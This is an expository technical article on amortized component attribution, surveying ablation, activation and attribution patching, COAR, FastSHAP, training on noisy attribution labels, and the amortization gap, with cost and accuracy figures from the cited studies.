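# Amortized component attribution: predicting which parts of a neural network produced an output, and the accuracy this costs

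## Component attribution for a single input and what it costs

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers, each containing many smaller functions. In an image classifier, these include convolution filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond to one local pattern. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, they include attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which are single units in the layers between the attention layers. A *component* is whichever of these parts a researcher chooses as the unit of analysis. *Component attribution* gives each component a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output on a single input.

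A faithful set of component scores for one picture can take tens of thousands of runs of the model, and each new picture needs its own set. Amortized component attribution would avoid repeating this work. Researchers would compute scores for many inputs, train a second model (an *attribution predictor*) on the results, and then get scores for a new input in a single pass. The name comes from amortized inference in statistics, where a trained network outputs the probable causes of an observation so that they don't have to be worked out from scratch each time. No published system appears to do this yet for a full set of component scores, so the evidence has to come from closely related methods. Whether a predictor is worth training depends on how researchers now score components one input at a time, how much computation that takes, and how good the scores are.

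### Switching parts off

The basic tool is *ablation*, in which a researcher switches a component off, or overwrites it with a neutral value, and records how the output changes. If setting a filter's weights to zero makes a classifier's "dog" score for a picture drop sharply, the filter mattered for that picture.

In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one that differs in some controlled way, copies one component's activation (the numbers it produces) from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measures the change in the output. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers corrupt the sentence by swapping a name and measure the gap between the two names' logits, which are the raw scores the model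 assigns to words before turning them into probabilities. Every component needs its own forward pass, or run of the model from input to output (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026), so n inputs and k components require on the order of n × k passes (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025).

Ablating parts one at a time shows the effect of losing each part on its own. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) take on the harder task of predicting the output after any set of parts is ablated. They write f(z, C′) for the model's output on input z with the set of components C′ ablated, and call this the component counterfactual. The output has to be a single number, so for classifiers they use the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes.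 The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is right.

With N components there are 2^N possible sets, far too many to try. A linear attribution stands in for all of them with N scores and a constant:

f(z, C′) ≈ b + the sum of the scores w_i over every component i that is *not* in C′

The score w_i is then the predicted drop in margin from ablating component i, regardless of which other components are missing, which is a strong assumption. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is wrong for networks whose parts interact, and they treat how well it works as an empirical question. They test *faithfulness*, which is how well an attribution predicts what the model does when someone ablates or patches its components.

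### COAR, step by step

Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), handles one input z as follows.

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction of all components, say 5%.
2. Set the weights of those components to zero, run the model on z, and record the margin.
3. Repeat many thousands of times. The result is a table in which each row has a string of zeros and ones, marking which components were missing and which were present, together with one margin.
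4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the zeros and ones. Its coefficients are the scores.

Each new input requires repeating the forward passes and the regression. Shah and colleagues ran the method in three main setups. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet is a large set of photographs. The ResNets are convolutional networks, and the ViT is a transformer for images. The last column of the table gives the number of ablations divided by the number of components.

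| Model and data | Component | Components | Fraction ablated | Ablations per input | Ablations per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | convolution filter | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | convolution filter | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | row of a weight matrix | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

Each ablation takes one forward pass. Even for the small model, covering the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures takes 500 million passes. The number of ablations also grows more slowly than the number of components, so the larger models' scores are estimated from far fewer ablations per component.

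Shah and colleagues tested the scores by ablating subsets not used in the regression and computing the Pearson correlation between actual and predicted margins, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means none. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with 5% of filters ablated, COAR averaged 0.65. The best of the four other methods, leave-one-out, reached 0.34. It ablates each filter individually and adds up the effects, which takes about 22,700 passes, less than a quarter as many as COAR.

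The comparison somewhat favors COAR, because the test removes 1,136 filters at a time, as COAR's training did, while leave-one-out removes only one. COAR's accuracy falls as the test moves away from its training condition: on CIFAR-10 the correlation goes from 0.74 with 10% of filters ablated to 0.68 with 15%. And 0.65 is not very high in absolute terms. It corresponds to about 42% of the variation in the margin, so even this compute-heavy method leaves more than half unexplained. Part of the remainder must be noise from too few ablations and part must be real interaction between filters, and the correlation alone cannot separate the two. Noise may not explain all of it, since using a fifth of the ablations lowers the CIFAR-10 correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65, which suggests that adding more would bring slow gains. On the ResNet-50, a fifth of the ablations is 20,000, fewer than the number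 of scores to estimate, and COAR still beat leave-one-out.

Results on language models vary more. For GPT-2, a small, widely studied model, Shah and colleagues scored 64,512 weight vectors on short children's stories and got an average correlation of 0.85 with 2.5% ablated. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, they merged weight vectors into blocks of ten because of the model's size, and got 0.66. They stopped at 1,000 stories and 500 questions, presumably because each story took 200,000 passes and each question took 100,000.

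COAR makes new measurements for each input, so unusual inputs pose no special problem. This advantage will be hard to match with a trained predictor. On deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COAR's correlations stayed between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit models by removing the components they identified, including the filters behind a planted backdoor.

### Cheaper scores from gradients

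The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides component attribution methods into those that perturb components, those that fit a linear approximation, as COAR does, and those that use gradients. Gradient methods are already fast, so a trained predictor must offer more than speed to improve on them.

*Attribution patching* is the standard approximation to activation patching. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that a patch would make to it, and M the output measure. Activation patching finds M(a + δ) − M(a) by running the model again. Attribution patching estimates this difference by multiplying the gradient of M at a by δ. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so computing all the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

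The estimate extrapolates a straight line from one point. If the output is flat near a but falls further along, the gradient is close to zero and the method underrates a component that matters, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes. *Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points on the straight line between the two activations. The version that needs less compute moves all components along the line together. A stricter version moves one component at a time, so its compute again grows with the number of components.

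*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Much of this variation occurs within a single model. For Gemma-2-2B, the error was 7% on comparing two-digit numbers, 17% on the Mary-and-John task and 52% on recalling facts. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head known to take part in the Mary-and-John task by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when its true effect ranked 7th.

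Zhang and Wang also traced where the error comes from. Expanding M to second order gives

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. H depends on everything the network does downstream of the component. They found this network-level curvature to be 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own, with almost no correlation between the two, so fixes that look only at the component miss most of the problem. An earlier result fits. Many had suspected layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside transformers, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution patching became no more accurate in a GPT-2 from which the step had been removed.

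Computing the second-order term takes only one more backward pass per component. Zhang and Wang add this term back, using several small steps where one large step would overshoot. This cut the error from 20% to 3.5% on the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall in the same model. The strict form of integrated gradients is about as accurate as this method on small models, but at 8 billion parameters it would need around 25 GPU-days per task.

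Other recent comparisons show the same unevenness. In two models that control robots from camera images and natural-language instructions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation between attribution patching and activation patching of 0.946 for one (GR00T N1.7) and 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the other (π0.5). This suggests that a good match in one model doesn't make the method reliable in another. An even simpler shortcut measures how much each component adds directly to the final score and ignores what later layers do with it. In a model trained to rate the helpfulness of answers, *reward-lens* (2026) reports that this shortcut ranked the last layers highest, while patching ranked the first layers highest.

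*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a better single-pass method, which sends the direction of the target word backward through a linearised copy of the network. Over all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, its scores correlate at 0.80 with those from exact activation patching. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, is 0.905 among the heads that have a real effect. It is 0.39 over all heads because about 900 of them have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. On long reading-comprehension prompts, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

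The newest approach, from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), combines fast estimates with exact measurements. The errors of attribution patching on a single prompt tend to share a sign, so the method patches a small sample of neurons exactly, takes the median error, and shifts the estimates for all the other neurons by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. On a 32-billion-parameter model, with only 1% of the neurons measured, it lowered the error by 14% to 18%, leaving an error of about 1% of the summed effects. These results are for single neurons and may not hold for attention heads.

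Zhang and colleagues' second experiment uses a limited form of amortization. Each component's error also tends to recur across prompts within a task, so they measured it on some calibration prompts, stored the average, and added it to the estimates for later prompts without further patching. For factual recall, this cut the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79%, and they projected that it would save compute overall after 500 to 2,700 prompts. On the Mary-and-John task in one model, it increased the error by 52%. Unlike an attribution predictor, this method applies the same correction to a component whatever the input, and it corrects averages over many prompts rather than the scores for any one prompt.

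A trained predictor would use thousands of times less compute than activation patching or COAR, but would save almost nothing over attribution patching, which needs only three passes. To be worth using instead of attribution patching, it would have to be more accurate. How hard that is depends on what it is meant to predict. The corrected gradient methods predict the effect of patching one component at a time well on some tasks and poorly on others. Competing methods are much weaker at COAR's task, which is to predict the effect of removing hundreds of components together. One of the four alternatives that Shah and colleagues tested was closely related to attribution patching, and on the ResNet-50 it did no better than leave-one-out's 0.34.

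### Why the expensive answer is not the truth either

A predictor is trained to reproduce the *reference attribution*, which is the attribution a per-input method reaches with enough computing time. Even a predictor that does this perfectly will have the reference attribution's faults, several of which remain however long the per-input method runs.

The scores depend on what replaces the missing part. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists the usual options as zero, the component's average value, its value on a random other input, added noise, or its value on a neutral version of the same input. These can produce very different scores. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the difference in ten trained networks modelled on the fruit fly's visual system, which were small enough to ablate each of their 604 connection types one by one. Attribution patching designed for replacing a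 connection's signal with its average had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects of that replacement. Scores designed for setting the connection to zero had a correlation of only 0.126 with those same effects. Yet both versions were good at picking out the twenty most important connections. The choice of replacement therefore has fairly little effect on which components are identified as most important but a large effect on the sizes of the scores, which is a problem for predictors because they are usually trained to match those sizes.

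Shah and colleagues found more agreement when they halved activations instead of zeroing them. The two sets of scores were similar, and each predicted the effects of zeroing. But halving and zeroing both shrink the activations, so this is a mild test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examined the known *circuit* for the Mary-and-John task, a small subgraph of heads and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and found that the circuit's faithfulness score changed systematically with the type of ablation. Patching and ablation can also disagree in principle, because patching tests whether a component is sufficient to change the answer, while ablation tests whether the answer needs it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that in some cases patching any single component flips the decision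 but ablating any single component does not.

Ablation also puts the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. Shah and colleagues note that setting a component's weights to zero shifts the activations of everything downstream rather than removing the component, and that the scores describe the model's reaction to that shift. They chose their ablation fractions partly for this reason, since a ResNet loses much of its accuracy when 15% of its components are zeroed. Patching has the same weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier findings that patched activations commonly fall outside the normal range, sometimes harmlessly, and that a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. None of the prior work it lists provides a ground truth for telling the harmful cases from the harmless ones, and the paper sets out to provide one.

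Giving each component a single score also assumes that the components' effects add up. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) fitted one score per attention head on a name-completion task and used the scores to predict the results of ablations not used in the fit. The additive model explained about 76% of the variance, and adding terms for interactions between groups of heads improved on a similar additive fit. That is respectable as an average, but the errors can be concentrated in the components that matter most.

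The best-studied case is again GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John sentence. Three heads, the name movers, write the correct name into the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating all three lowers the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports the effects of individual backup heads before and after the name movers are ablated. One head's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Another's goes from −0.36 to +0.24, and because this head hurts the answer in the intact model but supports it after the ablation, no single score can be right for it.

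More generally, Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can get the same score from any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model, including activation patching and all its gradient approximations. COAR ablates many components together, so in principle it can distinguish the two, but the ablations it needs are rare. When each run ablates a random 5% of components, any particular three are all ablated in about one run in 8,000, or roughly a dozen times in 100,000 runs. The regression then averages those dozen runs with tens of thousands in which the backup stayed dormant.

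## Training one predictor to replace the per-input computation

COAR can't reuse the 50,000 ablations it runs for one picture of a dog to compute scores for the next picture, even if it shows almost the same dog. *Amortization* shares this work across inputs. The reference attribution w\*(x) of an input x is a list with one score per component. An amortized method trains a function w_θ(x) to approximate w\*(x) over a distribution of inputs, then uses the same parameters θ for every input, including new ones. The function is usually a neural network, but it can be very small. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains only one coefficient per attention head.

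By this definition COAR is not amortized, although it also trains a model by regression and tests it on unseen cases. Those cases are new sets of ablated components for the same picture. The regression's only input is the string of zeros and ones marking which components are present, so it can't account for a different picture. Datamodels, an earlier method that scores training examples instead of components, are not amortized either. The method trains many models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a regression that predicts the output on one test input from the list of examples in each subset. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Amortization* that the scores in datamodels are the regression's coefficients, whereas an amortized method has to produce scores as its predictions.

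### Two ways to train a predictor

The obvious way is *regression-based*. Researchers run the per-input method on many training inputs and fit the predictor to the results by minimising

L_reg(θ) = average over x of ‖w_θ(x) − w\*(x)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all components. This works for any attribution method, but the whole cost of the per-input method on the training inputs falls due before training can start.

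*Objective-based* training needs no labels. Many attributions are by definition the scores that minimise some objective h(w; x). In COAR, h is the average squared error in predicting the margin after random ablations. Researchers can skip the separate minimisation for each input and train the predictor to make h small directly:

L_obj(θ) = average over x of h(w_θ(x); x)

Each training step runs the model only a few times on the inputs drawn for that step. The predictor pools information from similar inputs, so no single input needs enough runs to determine its scores on its own.

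### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a predictor this way. It scores features of the input, such as the columns of a table or the patches of an image, and not components of the network. The scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. Let v(S) be the model's output for some class when only the features in the set S are visible. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

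φ_i = (1/d) × the sum, over every set S without i, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where C(d−1, |S|) counts the sets of that size. In other words, φ_i is the average gain from revealing feature i to a set of a given size, averaged again over all sizes. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible.

Shapley values also solve a least-squares problem. They minimise the average of (v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of φ_i over i in S)², where ∅ is the empty set and S comes from a distribution that favours very small and very large sets. The scores must also add up to the difference between the output with all features visible and the output with none. KernelSHAP, a popular per-input method, samples some sets and solves this problem for one input. FastSHAP makes the same expression its training loss:

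L(θ) = average over x, y and S of (v_x,y(S) − v_x,y(∅) − the sum of φ_θ,i(x, y) over i in S)²

Here y is the class. At each step, the training procedure draws an input, a class and a set of features, computes the predictor's scores, runs the classifier with only those features visible, and adjusts θ to reduce the squared error. If the scores don't add up to the required total, the procedure can spread the difference equally over the features, which provably brings the scores closer to the true values. Jethani and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the minimum of this loss gives the exact Shapley values. One random set per step gives very noisy gradients, so they use several sets per input and pair each set with its complement.

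The FastSHAP paper measured accuracy on tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, using KernelSHAP run to convergence as the ground truth. On three of the four datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP pass, and the best per-input method needed 200 to 500. Per-input methods keep improving with more evaluations, but FastSHAP's error is fixed after training.

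Computing converged Shapley values for images took too much computation, so the tests removed or revealed patches in order of their scores and measured the change in a classifier's accuracy. The results were more mixed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell fastest with FastSHAP when the most important patches were removed first, with an area under the curve of 0.42 (lower is better) against 0.54 for the stronger of two versions of KernelSHAP. When the most important patches were revealed first, that version of KernelSHAP did better, at 0.86 against 0.78. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gradient method GradCAM came within 0.01 of FastSHAP on the removal test without any training.

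A low value of FastSHAP's loss also guarantees less than it seems to. Covert and colleagues show that for suitably smooth and convex objectives

(α/2) × L_reg ≤ L_obj − (its lowest possible value) ≤ (β/2) × L_reg

where α and β bound the curvature of h from below and above. For Shapley values, α shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. With many features, then, a predictor can come close to the lowest possible loss while some of its scores are still far off.

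### Training on noisy labels

Covert and colleagues return to regression-based training and ask how accurate the labels need to be. Suppose each training input x is labeled with a random estimate w̃(x) that takes little compute, for instance from KernelSHAP with a few hundred samples, instead of w\*(x). They define two measures of the estimate's error, each averaged over inputs. The bias B is the squared distance between w\*(x) and the mean of w̃(x) over repeated estimates. The variance N is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that mean.

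Let L̃ be the training loss with noisy labels. For any one input, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖w_θ − w̃‖² = ‖w_θ − E[w̃]‖² + N

So L̃ − N measures how far the predictor is from the average label. The average label is itself a distance √B from the truth, and the triangle inequality then gives a bound on both sides:

(√(L̃ − N) − √B)² ≤ L_reg ≤ (√(L̃ − N) + √B)²

If the labels are unbiased, then B = 0 and the true loss L_reg equals the noisy loss L̃ minus N. The noise N adds only a constant, so a predictor that minimises L̃ also minimises L_reg. If the labels are biased, a predictor that reduces L̃ to its minimum, N, still has a true loss of B. More training can't reduce this error, because the predictor has already learned the wrong function.

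Noisier labels still require more training steps, at least for a linear predictor trained on unbiased labels with stochastic gradient descent. For this case, Covert and colleagues prove that the expected error after T steps is at most a multiple of (variance + a constant)/(T + 1), with the variance weighted towards large inputs. They expect the same of neural networks but don't prove it.

In their main experiment, they computed Shapley values for 196 patches per image on Imagenette, using 9,469 training images. They trained a vision transformer on labels from 512 KernelSHAP samples per image, then compared its predictions for 100 images with the results of running KernelSHAP for a million samples. The predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples, roughly 40 times the number used for each label.

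That figure leaves out the cost of training, so another comparison gave KernelSHAP and the predictor equal compute. KernelSHAP used its default of 2,440 samples per image. The predictor's labels used 2,257, and the compute for the remaining 183 went to training, which was enough for up to 50 passes through the data. The predictor had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 images to nearly 10,000, and its advantage grew with size. On images outside the training set, it still had the lower error for most sizes. Objective-based training did about equally well for the same compute, with FastSHAP slightly more accurate at the largest budget. At least for Shapley values, then, the choice between the two ways of training can be based on convenience. None of these results has error bars.

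The best evidence for the theory comes from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias. The predictor trained on its labels was less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures, while predictors trained on the other two estimators were more accurate than their labels. SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three, so choosing an estimator by label accuracy alone would often have picked the wrong one.

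Covert and colleagues saw similar gains in data valuation, which scores each training example by how much it improves a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, score estimates from five samples each correlated at 0.58 with the converged scores, and the predictor trained on them reached 0.81. On two tabular datasets, the benefit was small with 250 examples and grew as the number of examples increased towards 10,000.

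Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect equally over all sets of features, and LIME scores, which come from a weighted linear model fitted to random sets, were harder to predict. Unlike Shapley values, neither has to add up to a fixed total, and the size of the scores varied greatly between images, so a few images with large scores dominated the squared error. The predictor fitted those images and predicted nearly zero for the rest. As a result, it had a lower squared error than the labels it was trained on but ranked the features less accurately. Scaling every label to the same length improved the ranking, at least for the noisier labels, although it introduces some bias.

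### What would carry over to component scores

The mathematics of both kinds of training largely transfers to component scores. COAR's regression has the same form as the one in datamodels, with components in place of training examples. Covert and colleagues prove that if each training example enters the subset independently with a fixed probability, the least-squares score is a simple average of differences. For components, this gives

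w_i = (average margin with component i present) − (average margin with component i ablated)

where the other components are ablated at random. Anyone can estimate this without bias from a modest number of runs, and every run helps to estimate every score. Covert and colleagues suggest training on such estimates for datamodels but leave the experiment to others.

The match with COAR isn't exact, because Shah and colleagues ablate exactly 5% or 10% of the components each time. The number of components present is then constant, so adding the same amount to every score and lowering the intercept b to compensate leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data can't determine the overall level of the scores. Ablating each component independently with probability 5% removes this problem and makes the formula above apply. It also removes the weakness of FastSHAP's loss in high dimensions. If q is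 the probability that a component is present, a short calculation gives

L_obj − (its lowest possible value) = q(1 − q) × L_reg

whatever the number of components. A predictor trained by the objective-based route, on randomly ablated runs and with no labels, would therefore approach the correct scores in step with its loss.

Noise is a bigger obstacle. Let N_c be the number of components, m the number of runs per input, and R² the share of the margin's variance that additive scores can explain. For the difference of averages above, the total variance of the labels relative to the total squared size of the true scores is about

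N_c / (m × R²)

For the ImageNet ResNet-50, N_c is 22,720, and COAR's accuracy implies that R² is at least 0.42. With 1,000 runs per image, the noise would be 23 to 54 times as large as the signal. The ratio was about 2 for the five-sample CIFAR-10 labels, which had a correlation of 0.58. Reaching that ratio here would take 11,000 to 27,000 runs per image. That is a four- to ninefold reduction from what COAR uses, much smaller than the fortyfold gain on image patches.

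Noisier labels might still work with more training images. In the bound for linear predictors, halving the runs per image and doubling the number of images leaves the contribution of noise unchanged and halves the rest of the bound, which favours using many images with few runs each. Covert and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work. Their networks also predicted scores for at most 196 features per class, far fewer than the tens of thousands of components that would need scores here.

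COAR's regression would be a risky way to produce training labels with little compute. With a fifth of the usual ablations on the ResNet-50, there are fewer runs than scores to estimate, so the solver needs an added assumption, such as that scores are small, and this biases the result. The difference of averages is noisier for any one image but unbiased, and the failure of SGD-Shapley suggests that this difference would make the better label. COAR's scores may also have the same scale problem as Banzhaf values, since neither need add up to a fixed total. They would be exactly Banzhaf values if COAR ablated each component independently with probability one half.

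### When training pays for itself

Suppose that a per-input method costs c per input, while the predictor costs C_train to train and c_pred per input afterwards. For n inputs the totals are n × c and C_train + n × c_pred, which are equal at

n\* = C_train / (c − c_pred)

Training saves compute only if more than n\* inputs need attributions. The table below shows break-even points calculated from the running times that Jethani and colleagues report for FastSHAP. It includes DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values designed for neural networks, and integrated gradients, here applied to input pixels. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146 on Imagenette, and it then needed 0.04 minutes per 1,000 images.

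| Method replaced | Minutes per 1,000 images, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Minutes per 1,000 images, Imagenette | Break-even, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,500 images | 1,090 | 130 images |
| DeepSHAP | 5.4 | 130,000 | 6.0 | 25,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 800,000 | 0.92 | 170,000 |
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 2 million | 0.30 | 560,000 |

FastSHAP quickly makes up for the computation used to train it when it replaces a sampling method, but hardly ever when it replaces a gradient method. The same would be true of a predictor for component scores. If M training inputs get labels from m runs each, and the per-input method uses K runs, the predictor starts to save computation after n\* new inputs, where n\* is about M × m / K plus a term for fitting the network. If each label takes as many runs as the per-input method, m equals K and n\* is about M, leaving out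 the fitting term. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images labeled with 50,000 runs each, n\* is then about 10,000 new images, and cutting the labels to 5,000 runs each would lower it to about 1,000.

A single-pass predictor would save only two passes per input compared with attribution patching. Producing the less compute-intensive training labels would take 50 million passes, so the predictor would have to process 25 million pictures to offset them.

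The formula also assumes that both methods are equally accurate, so c should be the compute needed to run the per-input method until it is as accurate as the predictor. This can be far less than the compute needed to run it to convergence. A predictor also learns the scores of only one network. After that network is retrained or fine-tuned, its components may do different things, and at least part of the computation in C_train has to be repeated.

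### Explanations that encode the prediction

Objective-based training can also fail in ways that don't show up in its loss. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few important features, and a second network predicts the class from those features alone. High accuracy is supposed to show that the selector chose well.

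With one such method, L2X, a single pixel per image was enough to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw the whole image. No single pixel holds that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position, for example using one position for threes and another for sevens, and the second network had learned to read the class from that position. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards this, because the best solution selects at most one feature when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

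They also prove that these methods tend to leave out features that only decide which rule applies. In their synthetic data, the sign of one variable determined which of two groups of variables produced the label. Selecting the right group already reveals the sign, so including that variable does not improve the prediction. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them. A component that switches a network between two pathways would also tend to be left out, although an auditor would particularly want to find it.

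The remedy is to train the predictor separately from the selector. The EVAL-X test does this by training a network on randomly chosen features, so that it can't learn the selector's code. Under EVAL-X, accuracy from L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, which is close to chance. REAL-X, which trains its selector against a network of this kind, fell from 93.8% to 86.7%, and it selected the switching variable every time.

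EVAL-X doesn't detect every explanation that encodes the predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes ten-word explanations for a dataset of film reviews, built using nothing from the model except its predicted labels. They scored 83.7% on EVAL-X, above the cutoff for detecting encoding.

FastSHAP is much less exposed to this problem. Its masked classifier is fixed before the predictor's training begins, so there is no second network to learn a code. The sets of features are random, so the scores have to predict the output for whichever set is drawn. Regression on labels is safe for a similar reason, because the labels are fixed before the predictor is trained. Even so, Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the parameters of a linear model for each input can encode its prediction in those parameters.

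An amortized version of COAR would have this form, and its intercept b could mask bad component scores. A predictor could detect that a picture is easy to classify, output a large b and give every component a meaningless score. Its predicted margins would still correlate well with the true ones across many pictures. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the correlation over different ablations of a single picture, where b is constant and only the scores can explain changes in the predicted margin.

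## The amortization gap and the errors it is confused with

A predictor's scores can do badly on a picture for two reasons. The network's components may interact so strongly on that picture that no list of scores could predict the ablations well, or a good list may exist that the predictor failed to find. Only the second error comes from amortization, but the predicted margins are wrong in both cases, and the size of the error isn't enough to identify the cause. Researchers had the same problem with variational autoencoders, and their method for separating the two errors applies to component scores almost unchanged.

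### The split in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder generates data, such as pictures, from a short list of hidden numbers z. For a given picture x, the *posterior* p(z|x) is the probability distribution over the hidden numbers that could have produced it. Computing the posterior exactly takes far too long, so a neural network called the *encoder* takes x and outputs an approximation q, usually a Gaussian that treats the hidden numbers as independent. Training maximises the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), which equals log p(x), the log-probability of the picture under the model, minus a measure of the mismatch between q and the true posterior.

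Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the shortfall log p(x) − ELBO(q) the inference gap, and they split it in two. Let q\* be the best approximation of the chosen form for this one picture, for example the best independent Gaussian. Then

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q\*)] + [ELBO(q\*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, which remains even with the best answer of that form. The second is the *amortization gap*, which arises because the encoder uses one set of parameters for all pictures instead of solving the problem separately for each one.

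To find q\*, Cremer and colleagues ignored the encoder and optimised the approximation separately for each picture until the ELBO stopped improving. They did this for 1,000 handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,000 pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 100 pictures from a simplified CIFAR-10, all from the training data. For each dataset, they trained one model with the independent Gaussian and another with a more flexible form. The table gives the gaps in nats, the unit of log-probability when logarithms are natural.

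| Dataset | Approximation gap, Gaussian | Amortization gap, Gaussian | Approximation gap, flexible | Amortization gap, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

With the Gaussian, the two gaps were about equal on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the amortization gap was two and a half times the approximation gap. The flexible form nearly removed the approximation gap on CIFAR-10 but did not reduce the amortization gap. The approximation gap, unlike the amortization gap, depends on log p(x), which can only be estimated. Small differences in the approximation gap therefore mean little, particularly on CIFAR-10, where a check on simulated data put the estimate within about 1 nat of the true value.

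The approximation gap is likely to be a larger part of the total error in component attribution than it was in these autoencoders. An autoencoder's generator trains together with its encoder and can adapt to it. In the MNIST model trained with the Gaussian, the best Gaussian for each picture fell 1.4 nats short of log p(x), compared with 24.6 nats in the model trained with the flexible form. The first generator had apparently learned to have posteriors that a Gaussian fits well. A classifier finishes training before anyone fits scores to it, and nothing pushes its components to have additive effects.

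### The same split for component scores

Let L(w; x) be the average squared error that the scores w make in predicting the network's margin on input x after random ablations, with the intercept b set to its best value for those scores. The reference attribution w\*(x) is the list that makes L smallest. The error of a predictor w_θ then splits as before:

L(w_θ(x); x) = L(w\*; x) + [L(w_θ(x); x) − L(w\*; x)]

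The first term is the approximation gap. It depends on the network, the input and the ablation method, and no predictor of additive scores can reduce it. The bracketed term is the amortization gap, which can't be negative because w\* has the lowest possible error.

For example, a network might have three components, each kept with probability one half, independently of the others, in every ablation run. The reference scores are w\* = (2, 1, 0), and the predictor outputs (1.5, 1, 0.5). It underrates the first component by 0.5 and overrates the third, which has no effect, by the same amount. These errors cancel when both components are kept, and neither arises when both are removed, so in those runs the prediction matches the one from the reference scores. In the other half of the runs, only one of the two is kept and the prediction is off by 0.5, so the amortization gap is half of 0.5², or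 0.125.

The reference scores explain a variance of ¼ × (2² + 1² + 0²) = 1.25, so the predictor loses a tenth of the variance that additive scores can explain. With independent ablation, this fraction is always the squared distance between the predicted and reference scores divided by the squared length of w\*, here 0.5/5. It does not depend on the probability of keeping a component, which makes it convenient for comparing gaps between inputs.

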